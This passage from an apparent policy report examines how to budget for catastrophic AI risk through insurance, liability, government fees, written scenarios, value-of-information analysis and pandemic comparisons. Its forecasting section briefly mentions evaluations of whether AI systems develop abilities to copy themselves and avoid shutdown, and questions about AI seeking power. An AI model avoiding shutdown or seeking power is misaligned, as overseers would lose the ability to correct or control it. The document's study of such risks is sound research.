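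The insurer must also see what the developer does. Otherwise insurance creates moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else will pay for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers reduce harm despite this problem. Insurers can leave part of each loss with the policyholder, price policyholders individually, monitor them, or refuse to cover those who ignore safety standards. Trout expects insurance to work best for catastrophic accidents that mostly hurt outsiders, because companies' own customers already punish them for everyday product failures.

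The record of cyber insurance is mixed. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* presents it as a model because insurers ask detailed questions about security and charge less to companies with good safeguards. The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, who studied the same market in 2025, concluded that insurers competed mainly on price and breadth of cover, enforced their requirements inconsistently, and perhaps helped finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. Both accounts may be accurate, since insurers can give a discount for a well-completed questionnaire without much effect on losses.

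### A claim larger than the insurance industry

The broker Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had a little over $700 billion in capital in 2025. Suppose all insurers and reinsurers together have $5 trillion, which is a generous assumption. Spending all of it on the catastrophe in the worked example would cover 5% of the loss and leave nothing to pay other claims that year.

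A policy that pays at most $5 trillion has a fair premium of $0.5 billion, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, depending on which camp's probability is used. Spending 20% on safety would save the developers $0.15 billion, $1.5 billion or $15 billion, which is less than its $20 billion cost in every case. With the highest camp's probability, a 5% share would just pay for itself, compared with the 33% that cost-benefit analysis recommended for that camp. The insurance-based share is lower because the premium leaves out the 95% of the loss that the insurer would never have to pay.

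Investors outside the industry could supply more capital by buying catastrophe bonds, which repay less if a specified disaster happens. Tomei and colleagues think large AI incidents might create a market for these bonds. Existing catastrophe bonds, mostly for storms and earthquakes, totaled well under $100 billion in 2025, less than a thousandth of the loss in the worked case.

Solvency rules do not necessarily make insurers hold enough capital for such an event. EU rules require them to be able to survive all but the worst year in 200, but the middle camp puts the chance of its catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000 each year. An insurer that agreed with that camp could therefore sell unlimited cover without holding extra capital for it. Its premium might be close to the fair one, but if the catastrophe happened, it could go bankrupt and leave its customers' claims unpaid.

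### What insurers cover and exclude in 2026

Until recently, most business insurance covered losses from AI without mentioning it, an arrangement that lawyers call "silent AI". According to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, insurers are ending this arrangement because they have little loss history and one AI error can produce many claims. For example, a badly calibrated inspection system can pass an entire faulty production run before anyone notices.

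In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Carrier Management (2026) reported that the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability policies. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote an even wider exclusion for the policies that protect directors and professionals. It excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so policyholders might lose cover for a claim that only alleges they used it.

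More than 60 insurers had filed for AI exclusions by September 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Not every insurer with approval will use its exclusion. AIG has said it has no current plans to, and an attorney told Carrier Management in July that it might not become clear how widely insurers would use the exclusions until customers renewed their policies. Meanwhile, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes reports an industry estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in older policies never designed for them.

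A few specialist companies do sell AI cover. Armilla AI insures against poor performance, false output and regulatory violations, for up to $25 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million for AI agents. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

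Some of these insurers check how their customers use AI. AIUC requires certification against its own safety standard, with outside tests every quarter. At its launch, the company planned to provide insurance, audits and certification together (Fortune, 2025). An insurer that certifies a dangerous product may have to pay for the damage, which gives it a reason to be strict. CSIS also wants governments to license independent bodies to verify AI systems. The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that public licences and conflict-of-interest rules would prevent this, but Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the proposal, funded the CSIS paper.

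These policies are far too small to guide a catastrophe budget. Suppose a $50 million policy did cover the catastrophe in the worked example, which the camp with the highest risk estimate gives a 1% chance each year. The fair premium would be $500,000 a year, and cutting the risk by 30% would save the customer $150,000 of that. With $300 million of cover, the saving would still be only $900,000 a year, and no developer would move $20 billion into safety research to save that amount.

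Better data on present losses would not solve the problem either. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. These records can help an insurer price a copyright claim, but they include no disaster of the kind the camps disagree about. The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, judged in 2025 that generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of insurability, including the one for maximum possible loss. In 2026 the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey called such worries exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market should develop as it did for cyber risks. They may well be right about ordinary harms, but even a very large market might never price the risk of a disaster that kills ten million people.

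### The nuclear precedent

American insurers faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when companies would not build nuclear power stations without protection against accident liability. Insurers formed pools to spread the risk among many companies, but could offer only $60 million of cover per reactor. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress added $500 million of government indemnity and capped the operators' liability at the combined $560 million.

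Congress later shifted most of the government's share to the industry. By 2024 each nuclear site carried about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of every reactor in the country must contribute, up to about $16 billion in total. Beyond that they owe nothing, and Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the worst at an American commercial reactor, cost the insurance pools only about $71 million.

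The effects on safety were mixed. The government charged each plant an indemnity fee at a fixed rate per unit of maximum power output. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that this gave operators no reason to take more care, except perhaps by designing a smaller plant. The cap weakened their incentives further, because they did not have to pay for the worst accidents. The shared layer had the opposite effect, since each operator could receive a bill for someone else's accident. After Three Mile Island, the operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. How much the shared bill contributed to this is hard to know, because operators also feared that another accident would close the whole industry.

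Economists have tried to infer the price of a nuclear catastrophe from insurance premiums. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell used premiums for the lower layers of cover to estimate that the liability cap was worth about $22 million per reactor per year to operators. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office suggested about $600,000 in 2008. The highest estimate is nearly 40 times the lowest, even though nuclear power has decades of operating experience and a known number of plants.

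The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modelled on the nuclear industry's. A July 2026 report by AIUC, with co-authors from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, describes a version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If the pool held $30 billion, the two layers together would cover 0.03% of the loss in the worked case. CSIS also notes that a reactor accident happens in one place, under one regulator, while a fault in a widely used AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. An AI version of the Act would need a clear rule for which losses belong to the same event.

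### Compulsory insurance and punitive damages

Insurance makes a developer more careful only if the developer would otherwise have to pay for the harm. Weil and Arnold (2025) therefore argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that compulsory insurance probably won't work without liability. Weil wants strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if nobody can prove negligence. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* outlines the other parts of the plan, including insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

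Trout's 2025 article recommends a narrower requirement that covers only catastrophic harm, because under a broad one developers would mostly buy insurance against routine claims. Trout also wants the requirement to encourage the leading developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, as nuclear operators do. Trout would not let developers meet the requirement with a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because the parent would still bear the whole loss. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives. Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit from more demand for AI insurance, but says the company did not pay for the research.

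Insurance prices can't guide a safety budget for extinction risk, because nobody would be left to make a claim. An insurer could sell cover against extinction for next to nothing and never have to pay. Liability after the event fails for the same reason, and also when the damage exceeds the developer's assets.

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposes collecting the money earlier, after accidents that developers can still pay for. If an accident shows that a developer risked a far worse catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. Part of the damages could go into a fund for AI safety.

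The amount courts need to add to each award depends on how often such near misses occur. In the worked case, the middle camp's expected loss is $100 billion a year. With ten near misses a year, courts need to add $10 billion to each award on average. With only one a decade, they need to add $1 trillion, which could bankrupt most developers. The lowest camp's estimate would make the added amount ten times smaller and the highest camp's ten times larger, so a judge or jury would have to decide between the camps. A commentary for the Institute for Law & AI calls this estimate a "formidable epistemic challenge".

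Weil accepts that the proposal does not work for catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning. Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without making the catastrophe less likely. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil replied that damages should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated. A large award is useful if halving the number of near misses also halves the chance of catastrophe, but if it barely changes that chance, the award mainly gives companies a reason to hide the warning signs. Trout's 2024 paper adds that such damages might be unconstitutional in the United States, and that a company might find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety research.

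### Government as insurer of last resort

Trout would instead require anyone training a model above a certain size to join a government scheme and pay a risk-based fee in advance for each training run. The scheme would compensate victims of disasters too large for private insurers. Trout acknowledges that governments couldn't pay after an existential catastrophe either, but developers would already have paid the fee, which works like a tax on the danger they create. The government also doesn't need $100 trillion of capital to charge the fee, so the fee can leave out the largest part of the private premium.

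To set the fee, the government would survey independent experts and the developers themselves. It would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that asks each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than respondents predicted. Under certain conditions, answering honestly is the best strategy if most others do too. Developers have a reason to understate the risk, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's own fee. This would stop developers from lowering their own fees, though they could still raise their rivals'.

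The method rewards experts for reporting their beliefs honestly, but the camps in the worked case already do so and still disagree. If a third of the experts belong to each camp, the median probability is 1%, and a fee equal to the expected loss comes to $100 billion a year, as much as developers spend on research. The mean probability of 3.7% gives a fee of $370 billion. The government's choice between the median and the mean would then matter more than anything a developer did about safety. For the fee to reward safety spending, the experts would also have to agree on how much of the risk that spending removes.

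Trout would use some of the money for safety research that the developers choose. Under quadratic financing, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If one company gives $4 million, the project gets $4 million and no public money. If four companies give $1 million each, it gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. This favours research that several developers find useful, which each would underfund alone. Companies could gain by disguising one contribution as several, so the scheme would need protection against fraud.

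### Pricing written scenarios

Insurers have some experience estimating losses from disasters that have never happened. Under the American terrorism insurance programme, the Treasury sends them detailed scenarios of invented attacks. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and the insurers have to work out what they would owe for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

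*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar exercise for AI. One group describes a catastrophe as a sequence of specific events, and a separate group of underwriters estimates its yearly probability and the loss it would cause. The organisers add the result to the estimated loss from events that have already happened, publish the scenario and the figures, and commission another. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and leaves traces in New York subway cars that carry 5,000 people.

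In a simple version of their model, the expected yearly loss from one type of event is its frequency *λ* multiplied by its average severity *ξ*. The total is

*λ*₁*ξ*₁ + *λ*₂*ξ*₂ + …,

with one term for each type that people have observed or imagined. An analyst who has only a probability *π* of thinking of a scenario without the exercise will underestimate its contribution by (1 − *π*)*λξ* on average. Suppose underwriters give a scenario a yearly chance of 1 in 500 and a loss of $1 trillion, so that it adds $2 billion a year. If an analyst had a one-in-four chance of thinking of it alone, the average underestimate is $1.5 billion.

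A detailed scenario can also help set a budget for a particular safeguard. If screening requests for dangerous molecules would halve the probability of that $2 billion scenario, the screening is worth up to $1 billion a year. Underwriters may find it easier to estimate a safeguard's effect on one scenario than to estimate how much of all AI risk a 20% safety share removes, because they can follow the scenario step by step and see where the safeguard would interrupt it.

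Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and underwriters apart so that the underwriters can reject a frightening but implausible story. This could reduce exaggerated estimates, but only if the underwriters do not share the writers' fears. They also assume that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero, but adding scenarios will not correct a mistake that all the underwriters make. The organisers must keep the scenarios from overlapping, or they will count some losses twice. However many scenarios they use, they will miss any catastrophe that nobody has imagined.

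The terrorism exercise is a precedent for only half of the method, because the Treasury asks insurers how much an attack would cost, not how likely it is. In the worked case, the camps already agree on the cost and dispute the probability. The underwriters would have to estimate that probability, and since they would not be selling a policy, they would lose no money if they got it wrong.

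## Valuing research that would narrow the uncertainty

If surveys and insurance prices cannot settle the probability of a catastrophe, a decision-maker can pay for research that might. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding, instead of deciding now. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out the mathematics in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard developed it further in *Information Value Theory* (1966).

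The method sets an upper limit on what research is worth. For example, *The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention* evaluates a health programme for new students at British universities. Removing all uncertainty about whether to fund it would be worth £39 per student, or £18.3 million for one year's intake, so no study of the programme could be worth more than that.

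### Perfect information in the worked case

Let *B*(*a*, *p*) be the net benefit of safety share *a* when the true probability of catastrophe is *p*. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is

EVPI = E[maxₐ *B*(*a*, *p*)] − maxₐ E[*B*(*a*, *p*)].

The first term is the average result for someone who learns *p* and then picks the best share. The second is the result of the best single choice made without knowing *p*.

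If the decision-maker gives the three camps equal weight, the net benefits calculated earlier make a 33% share the best choice without research, worth $1,150 billion on average. Someone who knew which camp was right would spend nothing, 20% or 33%, depending on the camp, for an average net benefit of (0 + 100 + 3,670)/3, or $1,257 billion. Perfect information is therefore worth about $107 billion. Most of this, $97 billion, comes from the chance of discovering that the risk is tiny and saving the whole safety budget.

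Now suppose the weights are 90% on the lowest camp, 9% on the middle one and 1% on the highest. The best safety budget is zero, because even a 5% share loses $22 billion on average. But perfect information is worth 9% of $100 billion plus 1% of $3,670 billion, or about $46 billion, so it could make sense to spend billions on measuring the danger even when it makes sense to spend nothing on safety.

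Perfect information here means knowing the probability of the catastrophe, not whether it will happen. With equal weights, knowing whether it will happen would be worth $318 billion, but no study could establish that.

### A test that makes mistakes

Real studies make errors. If a study produces a result *x*, its expected value is

EVSI = E[maxₐ E[*B*(*a*, *p*) | *x*]] − maxₐ E[*B*(*a*, *p*)].

EVSI stands for the expected value of sample information. The decision-maker updates the weights after seeing the study's result, *x*, picks the best share of spending under the new weights, and averages over all the results the study might produce.

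A fairly accurate test for dangerous abilities is worth nothing if no result would change the budget. For example, a test might raise an alarm 80% of the time if the highest camp is right and 10% of the time if either of the others is. With equal starting weights, an alarm raises the weight on the highest camp from 33% to 80%, and no alarm lowers it to 10%. But even a 10% weight implies an average probability of 1.5%, above the 1.3% at which the largest budget breaks even. The decision-maker would therefore choose the largest budget, 33%, either way.

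With weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, the same test is worth $8 billion. The chance of an alarm is about 11%, and an alarm would raise the average probability from 0.28% to 0.92% and the best share for safety from zero to 20%.

Improving the test gives the following values, in billions of dollars:

| Alarm if the highest camp is right | Alarm if another camp is right | Value with equal weights | Value with weights 90, 9, 1% |
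|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0 | 8.0 |
| 80% | 1% | 0 | 26.8 |
| 95% | 10% | 30.5 | 12.2 |
| Perfect information | | 106.7 | 45.7 |

Someone who already plans a large safety budget gains from a test that rarely misses a real danger, because a negative result would not otherwise justify cutting the budget. Someone who plans to spend nothing gains more from a test with few false alarms. The two would commission different tests, even though they disagree only about the weights.

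### What climate research was worth

Economists have made estimates of this kind for climate change. Chris Hope of the University of Cambridge valued better knowledge of the transient climate response, the warming after 70 years in which carbon dioxide in the air rises by 1% a year. The traditional range was 1 to 2.8°C. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *The value of climate change research* (2015), halving that range would be worth $10.3 trillion in present value if done in time to adjust emissions by 2020, and $9.7 trillion if done in time for 2030. Hope calculated these sums with a model of the economic cost of climate change, assuming that governments would reset emissions to the best level once they had the new information.

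The second figure matters for judging the first because research should be credited only with what people wouldn't have learned without it. A researcher told Carbon Brief, a climate news site, that the difficulty of estimating climate sensitivity from past changes would eventually go away, though perhaps not for another ten years. If the range would have halved by 2030 anyway, research that halved it by 2020 was worth only $0.6 trillion, the difference between Hope's figures.

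Research may not narrow the range. Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser (2015) describe in *Climate Sensitivity Uncertainty* how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed its range for a related measure to 2–4.5°C in 2007, then returned to the earlier, wider range in 2013 and dropped its best estimate.

In *The value of information about solar geoengineering*, Harding, Belaia and Keith (2024) estimate that cutting the uncertainty about solar geoengineering's effectiveness by a third by 2030 would be worth about $4.5 trillion. Most of the gain would come from lower climate damage. As with AI, people dispute whether the research should go ahead at all.

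Estimates this large assume that someone will act on the results. Cooke and colleagues (2015) value a satellite system that could establish the rate of warming from a shorter run of data than existing systems need. They assume that a high measured rate would change climate policy. *Probabilistic reasoning about measurements of equilibrium climate sensitivity* puts the value of better observing systems in the trillions of dollars on a similar assumption, and stresses that measurements nobody uses have no economic value. An AI developer that tests its models for dangerous abilities without deciding what it would do about a bad result gets much less value from the tests than the formulas suggest.

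### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

Information is worth more when the decision-maker can still act on it. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to build on a wild area when later research might show that it was worth preserving. A developer can build next year on land left wild this year, but cannot restore the wilderness after building. Arrow and Fisher showed that the case for building now must account for losing the option to preserve the land, even if the decision-maker does not mind risk. The same year, Claude Henry found that replacing uncertain outcomes with their averages leads people to make irreversible choices too often.

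Suppose a new technology brings $1 billion in benefits in each of two periods. There is a 15% chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does $5 billion of damage in each period and nobody can withdraw it. Using it from the start gains $0.5 billion on average, but waiting one period to learn whether it is harmful, and then using it only if it is safe, gains $0.85 billion on average.

In the worked case, it would usually be a mistake to delay safety spending until the danger is clearer, though people sometimes use the same reasoning to argue for this. Suppose research will reveal which camp is right after two years, and the costs and benefits of safety spending build up evenly over the decade. With equal weights, a decision-maker who spends 33% for two years and then adjusts gains $1,235 billion on average. One who spends nothing until the answer arrives gains $1,005 billion, less than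 the $1,150 billion from spending 33% throughout and ignoring the research. Waiting does better than spending 33% throughout only if the answer arrives within about ten months.

### Learning by waiting or by using

Economists who apply this reasoning to AI disagree about how fast society should adopt it, mainly because they make different assumptions about where the information comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but might cause a disaster. After a disaster, some sectors cannot switch back. A sector should adopt the technology when

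gain from using it now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss if stuck with it after a disaster.

Here *μ* is the current belief that a disaster will ever come, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Every year without a disaster lowers *μ*, so more sectors adopt over time.

In their example, *μ* starts at 20%, *λ* is 5% a year and *η* is 50%. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Under their formula, only about 3% of sectors should have switched after 20 years and 78% after 40. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, the share after 40 years falls to 30%. Faster progress justifies slower adoption here because the damage grows with the technology's power. Delay also sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefit lies far in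 the future.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where people discover harm only through use. In his two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals its level of use as a fraction of full use, so using it at half scale gives a 50% chance.

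The numbers from the earlier example show how much this assumption matters. Suppose laboratory research has a 50% chance of detecting harm if the technology is harmful, and ignore discounting. The best level of use in the first period is then:

| Chance that the technology is harmful | No learning | Lab learning, irreversible | Learning by doing, irreversible | Learning by doing, reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
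| 15% | 100% | 0% | 71% | 100% |
| 22% | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

These figures come from maximising the model's payoffs directly, because two of the formulas in the January 2024 draft do not follow from those payoffs. At 22%, use loses money on average in the first period, but it provides information that makes the second period profitable. At 15%, irreversibility makes an optimist hold back under either kind of learning, though much less if use is the only way to learn.

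The right assumption depends on the harm. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which society can observe and respond to. Laboratory tests may also miss the way people adapt to a technology. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once millions of people use it. But waiting for a catastrophe that kills ten million people is not a sensible way for a government to learn about the risk. Smaller failures might give some warning, and Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use in a few sectors could be a useful experiment.

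In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a "sandbox" trial with a limited group of users, then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw the system. They find that a tax on expected harm does not achieve the best outcome, because developers have different beliefs about the risk and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs.

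### Adaptive speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both ways of learning in one model. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale it back down. The firm learns as the scale grows and as time passes, and it may know more than the regulator. It also cares less than the public about harm or gains more from success.

They show that the regulator should first work out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using only its own information. In each period, it then sets the level on that path as a cap and lets the firm choose any level up to it. The cap is adaptive, changing as the regulator learns. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reached a similar result with an adaptive quota and a fixed tax, for a regulator that learns as the technology develops.

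To see why a cap is enough, suppose the next increase in scale would bring the public $10 billion if the technology is safe and cost it $10 billion if it is dangerous. The firm receives the whole gain but bears only a fifth of the harm. The public would want to go ahead if the chance of safety were above 50%, while the firm would go ahead if it were above 17%. If the firm stops below the cap, it must have seen evidence bad enough that the public would want to stop too. The regulator therefore only has to keep the firm from going too fast, and it can do that without knowing what the firm knows.

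The speed limit is "robust" in the sense that it does at least as well in its worst case as any other policy does in its own. A policy's worst case is the way of learning and the private motives that would make the firm's behaviour worst for the public. Some other policies offer the same guarantee, but Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only one of them that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. This matters because a firm that expected a policy to change could alter its behaviour to influence the new one.

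The guarantee does not cover a mistaken starting probability. The regulator and the firm start with the same probability that the technology is dangerous, and the regulator uses it to calculate the cap. In the worked case, the camp with the highest risk estimate would set a much lower cap than the camp with the lowest, and the guarantee would hold for either cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the level and enforcement of the limits to democratic debate.

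Slowing down can also give safety researchers time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo add this to their model by letting a dangerous technology become safe at some rate, which may be lower at larger scales because the harm is harder to fix. The best policy is still a speed limit, but to set it, the regulator now has to estimate how productive safety research is.

### Which studies to fund, and when to stop

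To help rank possible studies, analysts can calculate the value of learning one unknown while the others stay uncertain. *Early economic evaluation of chelation therapy in kidney transplant recipients* puts the value of perfect information about a treatment at €5,081 per patient. Knowing only the rates of graft failure would be worth €4,095, so a study of graft failure should come first. A real study with up to 1,000 patients would be worth about €2,500 at most.

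For AI, the obvious candidates are the probability of catastrophe and the effectiveness of safety spending. Suppose the worked case's figures for how much risk each budget removes are also uncertain, and the truth is equally likely to be a tenth of them or 1.9 times them. The average is unchanged. In billions of dollars, perfect knowledge would be worth:

| What the research reveals | Value with equal weights | Value with weights 90, 9, 1% |
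|---|---|---|
| Which camp is right | 107 | 46 |
| How effective safety spending is | 91 | 2 |
| Both | 150 | 56 |

A sceptic should pay first for evidence about the danger. Someone who gives all three camps equal weight should pay almost as much to learn whether safety research works as for evidence about the danger. For that person, learning both is worth less than the sum of their separate values, because either finding alone could show that the 33% budget is a waste of money.

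Research is no longer worth funding when the cost of the next study, including losses from any delay, exceeds its expected value. It also has no value once every remaining plausible probability leads to the same choice, as when someone in the worked case has ruled out all probabilities below 1.3%. In Gans's model, when use is reversible and society learns by doing, spending money to limit harm also lowers the value of finding out about that harm early.

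### Evidence that may not change anyone's mind

The value of information depends on the disputed weights. Van Dorp and Mazzuchi explain in their lecture notes, *Value of Information* (2006), that if you consult a clairvoyant, the chance of hearing a given answer must equal the probability you already give it. Someone certain of the highest camp's 10% figure, or of the lowest camp's 0.1%, therefore expects a perfect study to confirm that figure and values the study at nothing. If someone gives the lowest camp a 99.9% chance of being right and divides the rest in the same 9 to 1 ratio as before, perfect information is worth about $0.5 billion instead of $46 billion.

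Discussion should in theory bring the camps together if they started with the same beliefs, but they may not have. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's result that rational people cannot disagree if they start with identical beliefs and know one another's current estimates and rationality.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested how far discussion could narrow disagreement about AI risk between 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. According to its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% over eight weeks, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments made during the project.

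Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups agreed that AI would probably surpass people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their estimates for a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were close: 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

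The institute traced part of the disagreement to broader habits of thought. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. No experiment on an AI model would directly test either starting point.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. But the result mattered to both groups, which is still a reason to fund such evaluations early. Most of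 the other leading questions mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group wanted to know about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power.

These results measure changes in belief, which do not always change the best budget. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, a forecaster puts the risk at 3% whether or not a deadly cyberattack occurs, so learning about the attack has no value. But a small average change in belief can be valuable if it includes a small chance of a large change. Suppose a sceptic in the worked case puts the risk at 0.12% and sees a 5% chance that an evaluation will raise this estimate to 2%. Otherwise the estimate will fall to about 0.02%. An estimate of 2% would move the best safety share from zero to 33%, for a net benefit of $470 billion. A 5% chance of that benefit makes the evaluation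 worth about $24 billion. A funder should therefore ask each camp which result would change its preferred budget, and how likely that result is.

Research must also produce results in time to affect spending. The worked case fixes safety's share for ten years, so evidence that arrives in the second year is worth nothing unless the share can be revised. If it can, perfect information after two years keeps 80% of the value it would have had at the start.

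Other scientists have had somewhat more success at changing one another's minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a 2025 study, surveyed researchers who had worked with their critics. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those collaborations could run an experiment and see the result. For both groups in the AI project, one highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds, so an evaluation that persuades a few respected sceptics might eventually influence many more.

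## How governments budget for pandemics of unknown probability

Governments prepare for pandemics without knowing when the next one will arrive or how many people it will kill. Work before an outbreak includes watching for new diseases, strengthening hospitals, and building factories that can switch to a new vaccine. To decide how much to spend, economists apply cost-benefit analysis to the expected losses. Health agencies usually list the capacities that a well-prepared world would have and add up the cost of the missing ones, which they can do without estimating the probability of a pandemic.

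### Four centuries of epidemics

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues compiled records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and drugs cut many later epidemics short. For each epidemic with a known death toll, they calculated its intensity, defined as deaths per year per thousand people alive at the time.

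Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 are too rare to estimate their probability reliably by counting them, so the team estimated the intensity of epidemics separately from how often they start. The distribution of intensities stayed much the same over the whole period, so the team used all the data to estimate it. The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold, so they used only the years 2000 to 2019 to estimate today's frequency.

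Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, turn this into a yearly probability. On the fitted curve, the share of epidemics with an intensity of at least *i* is

0.38 × (1 + 1.41(*i* − 0.001)/0.0113)^(−1/1.41).

The 0.38 is the share of epidemics with an intensity above 0.001, which is roughly the smallest intensity that is well documented in historical records. Covid-19 had an intensity of about 0.32, and the formula implies that 2.7% of epidemics are at least that intense. Seven of the latest 20 years had an epidemic, so the yearly probability of one at least as intense as Covid-19 is 35% of 2.7%, which is just under 1%, or an average of one every 105 years.

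Marani and colleagues originally put the interval at 59 years, but they later published a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), and Glennerster and colleagues used the corrected version. The original paper also gave an interval of 209 years for a pandemic as bad as Covid-19 might have been without lockdowns and other controls. These estimates differ by a factor of three or four, while estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

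The historical record is much less informative about the very worst pandemics. On the fitted curve, an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare, so each tenfold step in intensity adds about twice as much to expected deaths as the one before. The expected loss therefore depends on where the analyst caps intensity, the same problem Weitzman raised for climate change. Glennerster and colleagues cap it at 17.8 deaths per thousand people a year, based on the highest credible death toll for the 1918 flu.

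### From expected losses to a vaccine budget

Glennerster and colleagues estimate the cost of a pandemic by adding the value of lives, economic output and schooling lost. They value each life at $1.3 million, a world average. They estimate output losses by fitting a line to five past epidemics, which implies that a tenfold rise in intensity nearly triples the loss. They assume schooling losses rise in proportion to output losses, using the ratio from Covid-19.

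The expected losses from all future pandemics come to $17.8 trillion in present value. At a discount rate of 4%, this equals $712 billion a year, and deaths account for 73% of it. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | $712 billion |
| Pandemics half as likely | $356 billion |
| Pandemics twice as likely | $1,165 billion |
| No limit on intensity short of extinction | $1,486 billion |
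| Discount rate of 2% | $2,136 billion |

The dollar value assigned to a life affects the estimate about as much as all of these together. At the $10 million per life used in the worked case, the baseline would be about $4.2 trillion a year.

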